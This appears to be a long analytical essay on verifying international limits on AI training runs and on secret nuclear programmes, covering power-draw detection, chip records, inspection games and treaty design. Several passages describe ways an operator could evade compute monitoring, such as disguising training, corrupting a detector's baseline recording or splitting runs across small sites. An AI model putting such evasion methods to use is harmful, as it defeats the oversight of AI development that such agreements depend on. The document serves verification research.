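Large runs are easier to catch because they need more sites and inspectors have to find only one. Each tenfold fall in the computation needed for a run therefore multiplies the number of visits by about nine. A tenfold fall takes 2.1 years if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and about one year if it falls ninefold. Raising the chance of catching a run from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many visits, so algorithmic progress affects the inspection budget much more than the level of certainty the parties require. For scale, the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

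Power companies have found hidden users of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. By comparing readings from different points on its network, the utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

Unlike the growers, a cheating government might control the power company. Parshall's method works for a government that trusts its own grid data and is looking for violators at home. He leaves aside power generated off the grid, which matters more when the violator is a state. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers already have reactors that supply up to a few hundred megawatts. They also cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, so a satellite could photograph a forbidden site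 without anyone realising what it was for.

If a violator divides a run among many sites, more people have to know about it. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd. Spies and whistleblowers would therefore become more useful as sites became smaller, until the whole run fitted in one room.

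### Checking what declared chips do

At a declared data centre, monitors know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. The permitted work might be inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and electricity use can help distinguish this from training. During training, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle that is absent during inference.

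*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this beat even when it drifts. In simulations, the software needed only a meter that takes two readings a second. It detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples. Of eight ways to disguise training, only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of samples, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The disguise also raised the computation needed by 93% to 267% in small-scale tests.

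If monitors watched 500 large data centres, a 0.1% daily chance of a false alarm at each site would produce about 180 false alarms a year, ten times the number of inspections New START allowed each year. Other kinds of computing with a similar periodic pattern would cause more. The results also come only from simulated data centres, which may be less noisy than real ones.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip worked on a small model or sat idle. Earlier detection software was built using examples of training, and its detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson's software used only examples of permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training,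 including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. A large training run would affect many chips at once, so monitors could wait for simultaneous alarms. But an experiment with one chip cannot show how well that would work.

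Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the check by corrupting the initial recording of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level stopped the software from detecting one kind of hidden training, and caused no false alarms that might have warned the monitors. Inspectors would have to be sure that the chip was doing only permitted work during the initial recording, just as they would have to be sure that a reference warhead was real.

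### Tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs

Chips could also record their own activity. For example, a chip could regularly save a short code calculated from the state of the model being trained. Any change to the model would change the code, so inspectors could later repeat part of the run and check whether the codes match.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. The program might add up the operations in a training run and reveal only whether the total was below the threshold.

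Such a proof covers only the chips that take part, and depends on them to report their own activity correctly. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks. He considers it still conjecture that these methods would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Oxford AIGI, the university's AI governance group, expects that building a scalable system for highly sensitive computing may take a few years of intense effort.

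### Which methods AI could improve first

AI-assisted research will probably improve the analysis of power data first, because most of the work is software. Researchers mainly lack recordings from working data centres, which the owners could supply fairly quickly. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia support voluntary trials in its data centres.

Chips with secure records will take longer, since manufacturers have to build them and older chips will stay in use. If every new chip kept secure records from next year and the world's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would provide only 6% of that capacity after three years. But all of them would still exist, and at the threefold rate a violator would need only 1,200 of them. AI could also find flaws in the secure chips after companies had installed them, and fixing those flaws might require replacing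 the hardware.

A forecaster could ask experts whether, by the end of 2028, a meter outside the operator's control will detect at least 90% of hidden training runs in a working data centre with 1,000 or more chips, with at most one false alarm per site per year. They should also estimate how much computation the forbidden capability will need by then. If a few dozen chips can supply it, a meter that works only in large data centres will not help much.

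### When better analysis leads to less access

Daley's warning that states may offer less access as analysis improves is part of his wider argument that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. He attributes this to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Future AI might extract more from stored data, as it might from warhead measurements.

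When a state withholds data, it leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more data. Suppose monitors with complete records have a 60% chance of detecting a forbidden run, and better analysis software raises this to 90%. If the inspected state responds by withholding half its records, and detection falls in proportion, the chance drops to 45%, which is lower than before the software improved.

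How far this happens depends partly on the instrument. Kimpson's probe takes almost 200,000 readings a second from one chip, while Kimpson, Baker and Graham's meter needs only two a second for a whole site and probably reveals much less. Daley wants designers to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He also wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. He thinks these measures would slow the cycle but not stop it.

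He thinks any such agreement requires both sides to value warning of what the other is doing. Both must doubt that a small lead could become a lasting monopoly, and both must expect AI development to continue. Having to respond to a surprise in an emergency must also harm them more than secrecy could benefit them.

Faster AI research could undermine this condition. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and AI then doubles the pace of its research for a year while its rival continues at the old pace. Its lead would grow to 18 months of research at the old pace. A government that expected this would have little reason to warn its rival.

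A larger prize also raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. In a standard model that Parshall uses, cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is less than

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the gain equals the penalty, but monitors need a 95% chance if the gain is 19 times the penalty. They also have to find a training run before the violator has trained and copied the model, because finding it afterward gives no warning.

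### Lessons from nuclear verification

The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, US and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. The strongest monitoring system for each type of agreement had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though any undiscovered violations would be missing from this record.

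Early IAEA safeguards were weaker and repeatedly missed undeclared sites, as in Iraq. Monitoring of AI training could have the same weakness, since meters and secure records work best at declared data centres. Undeclared ones will become easier to hide as the computation needed for training falls.

Baker argues that secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents would be no worse for an AI agreement than the problems nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that engineers and governments prepare first. Engineers need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments need to set up an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, with the legal powers to expand it quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before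 long-range ones. Baker's argument applies to training on thousands of specialised chips, so it will become less relevant if a few dozen are enough.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme remains civilian, while arms-control verification helps states judge whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. Parshall's search for hidden chips within one country is closer to the IAEA's job. Under a US-Chinese limit, each government would need evidence of the other's compliance that it was willing to accept.

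Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They advise AI specialists not to plan around the worst case, and to do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. Experts spent two decades developing and testing the test ban's monitoring system. Daley considers that much too slow for AI. The table of chip numbers supports him, since even the slowest rate would cut the computation needed more than 3,000-fold in 20 years.

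A third country could help with the political problem. The Lowy Institute suggests Australia, which hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network and has no leading AI laboratory to protect. It concedes that China might not see a US ally as neutral, but thinks Australia could still contribute to an international body.

Critics object to the nuclear comparison. NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and limit. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and says countries are competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a treaty limiting "AI" in general, but a weaker one to a training threshold, because monitors can count chips and measure electricity. The objection to a threshold becomes stronger as better algorithms make those measurements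 a poorer guide to what a model can do.

Fujimoto and Benz cite another difference that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development and may give less weight to national interests. Daley thinks nuclear history is useful for its methods but a poor guide to what states want. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A race that one side hopes to win outright may offer no such basis for agreement.

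### What the United States and China have discussed

By late 2026 the United States and China had discussed warnings, testing and human control, but had made no agreement that anyone would verify. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

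Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House later that week. The US said they had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. China said only that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary efforts to reduce misunderstandings, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement.

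The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

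An alert channel depends on each side's honesty, so a state hiding a training run would not report it there. The planned exchange on testing is more promising because it could bring together the specialists who would have to agree on a meter or a chip record. A joint trial of a meter or chip record, even at one data centre in a third country, would be much better evidence that verified limits are coming than another statement about human control.

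## Modelling the race between detection and concealment

To estimate the chance that a violation goes unnoticed, a forecaster has to combine estimates of how fast sensors will improve and how fast ways of evading them will. Allison and Herzog built a model that does this for secret nuclear programmes. It is simple enough to check by hand, and several of its published results do not follow from its equations. Its main finding, that fast AI progress could overwhelm even large improvements in detection, depends mostly on the limits they assumed for progress in detection and concealment.

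### Two scores and the gap between them

The concealment index, P, covers technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as AI and 3D printing. It starts at 20 and follows an S-curve. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the index approaches a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits on what a hidden programme can do:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the growth rate. The 5 puts the curve at 20 when t is zero.

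The detection index, D, starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have mostly improved detection in bursts after crises. In the standard version, D gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these gains to the arrival of swipe sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite pictures.

The hider's lead, A, is P − D. It determines the chance that monitors detect an attempt:

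chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(κA))

The slope κ, set at 0.4, controls how sharply the chance of detection falls as concealment improves relative to detection. The chance never falls below 0.1, because a defector or a stray trace of material might reveal even a very well hidden programme.

States begin secret attempts at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years worldwide. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is then

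R = ∫₀¹⁰ λ × (1 − chance of detection) dt

At this rate, there would be an average of half an attempt per decade. Even if the hider were far ahead throughout, the floor would limit R to 0.45.

### The base case

In the base case AI progress is slow and g is 0.23.

| Year | Concealment, P | Detection, D | Hider's lead, A | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Almost 100% |
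| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 71% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | 21 | 10% |

The curves cross when 1 + 5e^(−0.23t) equals 120 ÷ 55, which gives t = ln 4.23 ÷ 0.23, or about 6.3 years. The detector upgrade in year 7 cuts the hider's lead from five points to one, but the hider regains the four lost points in about seven months.

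Detection collapses within roughly two years, so the decade divides fairly cleanly into a safe part and an unsafe part. The chances of evasion add up to the equivalent of 3.6 unsafe years. Multiplying this by the rate of attempts (0.05) and the share that escape the floor (0.9) gives 0.16, compared with the 0.17 that Allison and Herzog report.

### Slow, medium and fast AI

They ran the model at three growth rates, and then repeated each run with two changes. One change is a set of large early detector upgrades, worth 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, which also raise κ to 0.6. The other lets a visible advantage tempt more states to try:

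λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(A − 40)))]

With β at 0.1, the rate of attempts rises towards four times its normal level once the hider's lead passes 40 points.

| AI progress | Growth rate, g | Standard detectors | Early upgrades | Temptation | Upgrades and temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubles in 36 months) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium (25 months) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
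| Fast (7 months) | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The entries are the published expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years. If attempts occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the expected number. An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance, and 1.44 means a 76% chance.

The upgrades keep detection ahead for the whole decade if AI advances slowly, but if it advances quickly, they delay the point at which concealment overtakes detection by only about four months, from 1.1 years to 1.4. Concealment then climbs to almost 120, while the upgraded detectors stop at 82. When the model includes temptation, the upgrades do help, because a smaller lead for concealment tempts fewer states. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances quickly, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

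### Judgements behind the numbers

Nobody has measured either index. Allison and Herzog chose 20 and 50 to reflect a general view that detectors are ahead today, and they describe the temptation settings as plausible guesses without a precedent. Their browser version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), lets users change the main settings and describes the model as a conceptual framework, not a forecast.

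The rate of attempts has slightly better support. About ten technically advanced states could build a bomb but have not, and if each has a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year, the rate is 0.05 attempts a year. The paper checks this against the four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, gives 0.06 a year. But this count includes only discovered programmes, so it is a poor guide to how many states try when detection is failing.

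The fast growth rate comes from a trend in which AI capability doubles every seven months. Applying it to the whole concealment index assumes that hiding fissile material production gets easier as quickly as AI gets better, and the evidence for that is weak. Under that assumption, updating the rate to match METR's chart, where horizons have doubled about every four months, would raise the fast-AI result only from 0.40 to 0.42, because that result is already close to the maximum of 0.45.

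The slope κ matters more than it seems to. Allison and Herzog say they chose 0.4 to match a nuclear safeguards standard that aims for about 90% detection. But with that slope, detectors reach 90% with a lead of only five points. At the model's starting lead of 30 points, they miss about one attempt in 180,000, which is better than any inspectorate can do.

If detection today were 90% instead, κ would have to be about 0.07. The slow-AI result would then be 0.18, little different from before. But the early upgrades, with the same 50% increase in slope, would reduce it only to 0.05, a cut of about 70% rather than the 98% the article reports. The claim that upgrades nearly eliminate the risk under slow AI therefore depends on an implausibly sharp switch between perfect and useless detection.

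### Errors in the equations and results

Equation 2 of the article has the wrong sign. It makes the chance of detection rise as the hider gets further ahead, so that detectors with a 30-point lead would catch about six attempts in a million. Equation 5, the version given above, reverses the sign. The published results fit equation 5, so the error did not affect them, but the appendix repeats it in the formula for one of its charts.

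A second mistake affects the article's advice. According to the article, raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts under fast AI. In the equations, that number is proportional to one minus the floor, which would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, or by about 6%. Halving the number would take a floor of 55%. The article's appendix reports that lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by roughly a quarter, which fits the equations.

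The case for a much higher floor depends on how long programmes last, which the model leaves out. Each modelled attempt faces detection once, at the level that applies when it begins, while a real programme takes years and can be found in any of them. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of detection each year added up to 48% over 6.2 years. Later upgrades could also catch programmes that began when detection was poor.

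The results that include temptation are harder to reproduce. Integrating the equations numerically with the stated settings gives about 1.34 for fast AI, compared with 1.44 in the article. The table compares the computed and published values and adds a version with the temptation slope, β, set to 0.2 instead of the stated 0.1.

| Run with temptation | Published | Recomputed, β = 0.1 | Recomputed, β = 0.2 |
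|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Medium AI | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Medium AI, early upgrades | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Fast AI | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Fast AI, early upgrades | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A slope of 0.2 reproduces every published figure to within 0.01, so the simulation probably used a steeper curve than the one given in the article. The correction barely changes the fast-AI case, where the chance of at least one undetected attempt falls from 76% to 74%, but it does change the claim that temptation makes no difference under slow AI. In the article, the rate of attempts doubles when the hider leads by about 45 points, but with the stated settings it doubles at 33.

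The article also reports "elasticities", which are supposed to show how much the risk changes if the hider's lead grows by one point throughout the decade. The values are only each scenario's relative difference from the medium-AI result. For fast AI, for example, 0.54 is (0.403 − 0.261) ÷ 0.261. They do not measure the effect of one more point, although the conclusion cites them as support.

Allison and Herzog are only partly right that, when concealment grows steeply, bringing a detector upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. For the standard upgrades under fast AI, this is true without temptation, but the reduction is less than 0.01. With temptation, bringing the upgrades forward reduces risk by about 0.04, while doubling them reduces it by about 0.08.

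### If AI also speeds up detection

In all these runs AI accelerates only concealment, but it is also likely to speed up the analysis of monitoring data. If detection also follows an S-curve, from 50 towards 120, at the same fast rate as concealment, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.40 to 0.13. Temptation adds almost nothing to this number, because concealment never overtakes detection.

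However, new methods seldom come into use immediately, especially when rivals have to accept them. In the table, the whole detection curve therefore starts two or four years late, and the index stays at 50 until it starts.

| Detection under fast AI | Expected undetected attempts | With temptation (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard steps | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| S-curve, no delay | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| S-curve, two-year delay | 0.30 | 0.36 |
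| S-curve, four-year delay | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Detection stays ahead for the whole decade only if the delay is shorter than the time concealment takes to climb from 20 to 50. That climb takes about 13 months under fast AI, 3.9 years under medium AI and 5.5 years under slow AI. Faster AI therefore shortens the delay inspectors can tolerate, even when it helps both sides equally. This is probably the model's most useful result for forecasters, and it doesn't require much confidence in the exact scores.

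The ceilings matter even more than the delay. With no delay, lowering the detection ceiling from 120 to 110 raises the result from 0.13 to 0.30, and raising it to 130 lowers the result to less than 0.01. In the published runs, detection has a ceiling of 59 or 82 and concealment has a ceiling of 120, so detection is certain to lose if AI progress is fast enough, and the growth rate affects only when. Allison and Herzog justify concealment's ceiling by physical limits, but they give no similar argument for detection's much lower one.

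A forecaster would do better to ask experts directly how small a plant could become and still make enough material for one bomb a year, and what is the weakest sign of such a plant that any sensor could detect. The answers would be physical quantities, unlike a score out of 120.

### Inspection games

A single detection index also hides differences between methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator will look for the part of a monitoring system least likely to catch it, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If monitors would detect cheating 90% of the time at declared plants but only 30% of the time at undeclared ones, the system's effective detection rate is 30%. This estimate ignores practical difficulties that might push a violator towards a riskier route, and the possibility of spreading small violations over several parts.

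Inspection games start from this kind of choice. They are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a state that may want to break the rules, each allowing for what the other will do. The US government commissioned the first serious ones in the early 1960s. In the simplest version in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state complies if the chance of detection exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty), the threshold already given for limits on AI training. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6, the chance of detection has to exceed 40%.

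False alarms raise the threshold because they also hurt a state that complies. If the state loses 3 from a false alarm and false alarms happen 20% of the time, compliance has an expected loss of 0.6, and the threshold rises to (4 + 0.6) ÷ 10, or 46%.

They also weaken the inspector's own resolve. If the state always complied, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would be better off not checking. But if the inspector stopped checking, the state would cheat. The only stable outcome is one in which the inspector sometimes skips the check and the state sometimes cheats, with probability

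αe ÷ (αe + ps)

where α is the false-alarm rate, e is what a false alarm costs the inspector, p is the chance of detecting a violation and s is what the inspector saves by catching one. Suppose e is 1, s is 2, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 90%. The state then cheats 2.7% of the time. Perfect detection would reduce this only to 2.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce it to 0.6%. Allison and Herzog's model has no false alarms, so it cannot show the benefit of reducing them.

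The inspector can avoid this outcome by promising in advance to check every time, if the state believes the promise. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. The inspector may have to set a more sensitive alarm and accept more false alarms, but in the model the state then complies. A treaty that obliges inspectors to make a fixed number of visits has a similar effect, since they cannot quietly stop when they find nothing.

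Other inspection games concern how soon inspectors find a violation. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year catches everything, and inspectors can also make one lighter visit during the year, which has probability p of catching a violation already under way. Assume also that both sides play as well as they can and there are no false alarms. If the state sees the visit happen, it can begin cheating as soon as the inspectors leave, and the average time to detection is 1 ÷ (1 + p) years. If the state cannot tell when the visit takes place, the average is e^(−p) years.

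| Chance that the extra check works | Time to detection if the state sees it | If the state doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 months | 7.3 months |
| 90% | 6.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 100% | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |

At 90%, hiding the timing saves about six weeks, while making the check perfect saves less than two. Remote sensors are one way to check without being noticed. A forecaster should therefore ask whether AI will help the inspected state work out when the sensors are observing it, as well as whether AI will make the sensors more accurate.

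*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) collects many models of this kind. When the only aim is to find a violation quickly, the best inspection schedule depends only on technical quantities such as detection rates. Whether the inspections deter a violation also depends on how much the state values success and fears punishment. Sensor experts can forecast the technical quantities but have no special insight into what the state values or fears. Avenhaus also warns that a small change in what each side knows can alter the best strategy so much that experience with earlier models is little help in predicting it.

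Most inspection games hold technology fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models two countries that pause the development of advanced AI while computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause had lasted, the faster a country that resumed work in secret would catch up. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it broke the pause immediately, but only 5.7 months if it did so after two years.

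The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the costs and benefits, so the dates are only illustrative, but forecasters can use the model to estimate how much longer an agreement would last if monitoring became cheaper.

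### When both sides invest more

Allison and Herzog's model uses only the difference between the two indices, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why equal growth may still shift the balance. The paper is about attack and defence, but one of its examples, the search for software flaws, is similar to the search for hiding places. An attacker gains from each flaw it finds that the defender has missed.

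Carried over to verification, suppose there are N possible ways to hide a violation. The hider discovers h of them, the monitors discover w, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. The expected number that the hider knows and the monitors don't is

h × (N − w) ÷ N

If N is 100 and each side finds 20, the hider has 16 safe options. If better AI lets each side find 50, the hider has 25. At 80 each, the number falls back to 16, and at 100 each it is zero. Equal progress helps the hider at first, because the monitors still miss many of the options the hider finds, and later helps the monitors, because few options remain that they have not found.

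Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can hold the whole front. They suggest that the pattern is a reasonable starting assumption in many other cases.

The shift in the monitors' favour may come too late for a treaty, because a violator needs only one method that works. When each side has made 95 discoveries, the hider can still expect to have almost five methods that the monitors haven't found. That number falls below one only when both sides have found about 99 of the 100. However, AI tools may lead both sides to the same discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defender, since the monitors are then more likely to know whatever the hider knows.

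Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, though it could also arise without them. These include that the defender can eventually cover everything and that it wins wherever it has coverage. They doubt that missile defence could ever cover everything, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, two of ten missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 20 of 100 when each side fires 100. The attacker's advantage therefore keeps growing as both sides invest more.

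A forecaster can use this to ask whether monitors could ever cover every hiding place, and whether the number of hiding places is growing. In Parshall's figures for hidden AI training, the answer to the first question depends on the size of the site. A site with 20,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts, and only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask it, so inspectors could visit them all in a year. A 16-chip site could hide behind the meter of any building that uses at least five times as much power. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more power than such a site. Far fewer use five times as much, but there are still too many for inspectors to visit. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a forbidden run needs, the number of hiding places may grow faster than monitors' ability to check them.

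## Planning agreements when the forecast is uncertain

When states cannot predict how an agreement will affect them, they tend to give it an end date. Barbara Koremenos (2005) tested this in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, using a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a fixed term when uncertainty was greater and when they were more risk-averse. They were less likely to do so when a fixed term had greater drawbacks for them, for example because renegotiating is burdensome.

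In an invented example, two states share equally in an agreement worth 10 a year. After ten years, new technology will shift the benefits so that one state gets 8 and the other gets 2, and neither knows which it will be. A state that doesn't mind risk loses nothing by this, since it still expects 5 on average. A cautious state might value gains by their square root, so that each extra unit counts for less. It would then value the gamble the same as a certain 4.5 a year, and would give up as much as 0.5 a year to renegotiate an equal split, or 5 over another ten years. If the split could shift to 9 and 1, it would give up as much as 10 over the same period. If new talks took 7 from each side, they would therefore be worthwhile only in the more uncertain case.

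Her later dataset covers 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019), she classifies 60% of them as highly uncertain and reports that most have an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) puts the share at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones.

One of her examples is the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both groups sign, and by 1983 the parties had revised the quotas three times and cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8%. A state that expects its rival's sensors to improve faster than its own has a similar reason to accept inspections for only a few years.

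Fixed terms may also shorten negotiations, which helps when the technology could change during the talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones.

Koremenos judges success by how long cooperation lasts, not by how long any one agreement does. By that standard, Washington and Moscow did well, since a series of agreements limited their strategic weapons for most of the period from 1972 to 2026. But an end date leads to a new agreement only if both governments still want one.

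### Clauses for technology that does not exist yet

New START had a ten-year term that the parties could extend once, by up to five years. They used the full extension in 2021 and had nothing to replace the treaty when it ran out. American satellites could still count Russian launchers, so the limits that expired were still at least partly verifiable.

The NPT took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and kept holding review conferences every five years. After the extension, states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. The last three conferences ended without an agreed document, but the treaty remained in force.

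New START also let either side raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. In 2018 Russia announced several unusual weapons, including Avangard, a hypersonic glider, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The treaty covered Avangard because an existing type of missile carries it, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. US officials considered Poseidon a new kind of arm, but Russia replied that the treaty did not cover it. The clause gave each side only a right to raise the question. The commission last met in October 2021.

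The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, had a stronger clause. Its drafters thought that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles, so the parties agreed that systems based on "other physical principles" would need discussion and agreed limits. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which was working on space-based lasers, argued that this wording allowed it to develop and test them. Leading senators disagreed, Congress restricted the tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993. The clause survived this dispute, but it could not prevent the United States from withdrawing from the treaty in 2002 to build defences that used ordinary interceptor missiles.

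The Chemical Weapons Convention depends less on prediction because it defines chemical weapons by purpose. It bans any toxic chemical unless a state intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity suit that use. It therefore already banned Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, even though none of its lists included them. But routine declarations and inspections depend on the lists. Members agreed to add Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

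Some treaties allow for new monitoring methods. The test-ban treaty calls for members to examine additional technologies, such as satellites, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) notes that the Open Skies Treaty also allowed for new ones. Until the test-ban treaty enters into force, members cannot formally add a method, so its network still uses the four kinds of sensor that negotiators chose in 1996. The CTBTO has since improved those sensors and their software.

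Adjustable thresholds are rare in arms control, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has them. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member. Nuclear rivals are unlikely to let others outvote them, but they could agree on a formula for adjusting a threshold. A threshold for AI training could start at 10²⁶ operations and fall by a factor of three each year, to about 4 × 10²³ after five years. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of nine each year, the threshold would by then be 243 times too high.

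A trigger clause changes the rules when a specified event occurs. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, the limit rose, and the United States put larger guns on ships it had designed for 14-inch ones. Nobody could dispute that this trigger had occurred, but a technical trigger would be easier to dispute.

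The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a similar idea for AI. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. A treaty could likewise start monitoring at 10²⁴ operations if an independent test shows that 10²⁵ are enough for a forbidden capability. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored verification in 31 arms-control agreements. They expect reporting duties and trigger-based checks to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data.

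A standing technical body can prepare changes before anyone needs them. In 1976, 20 years before a comprehensive test ban treaty, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. The group ran three international trials, so negotiators in the 1990s had a tested design for seismic monitoring to work from.

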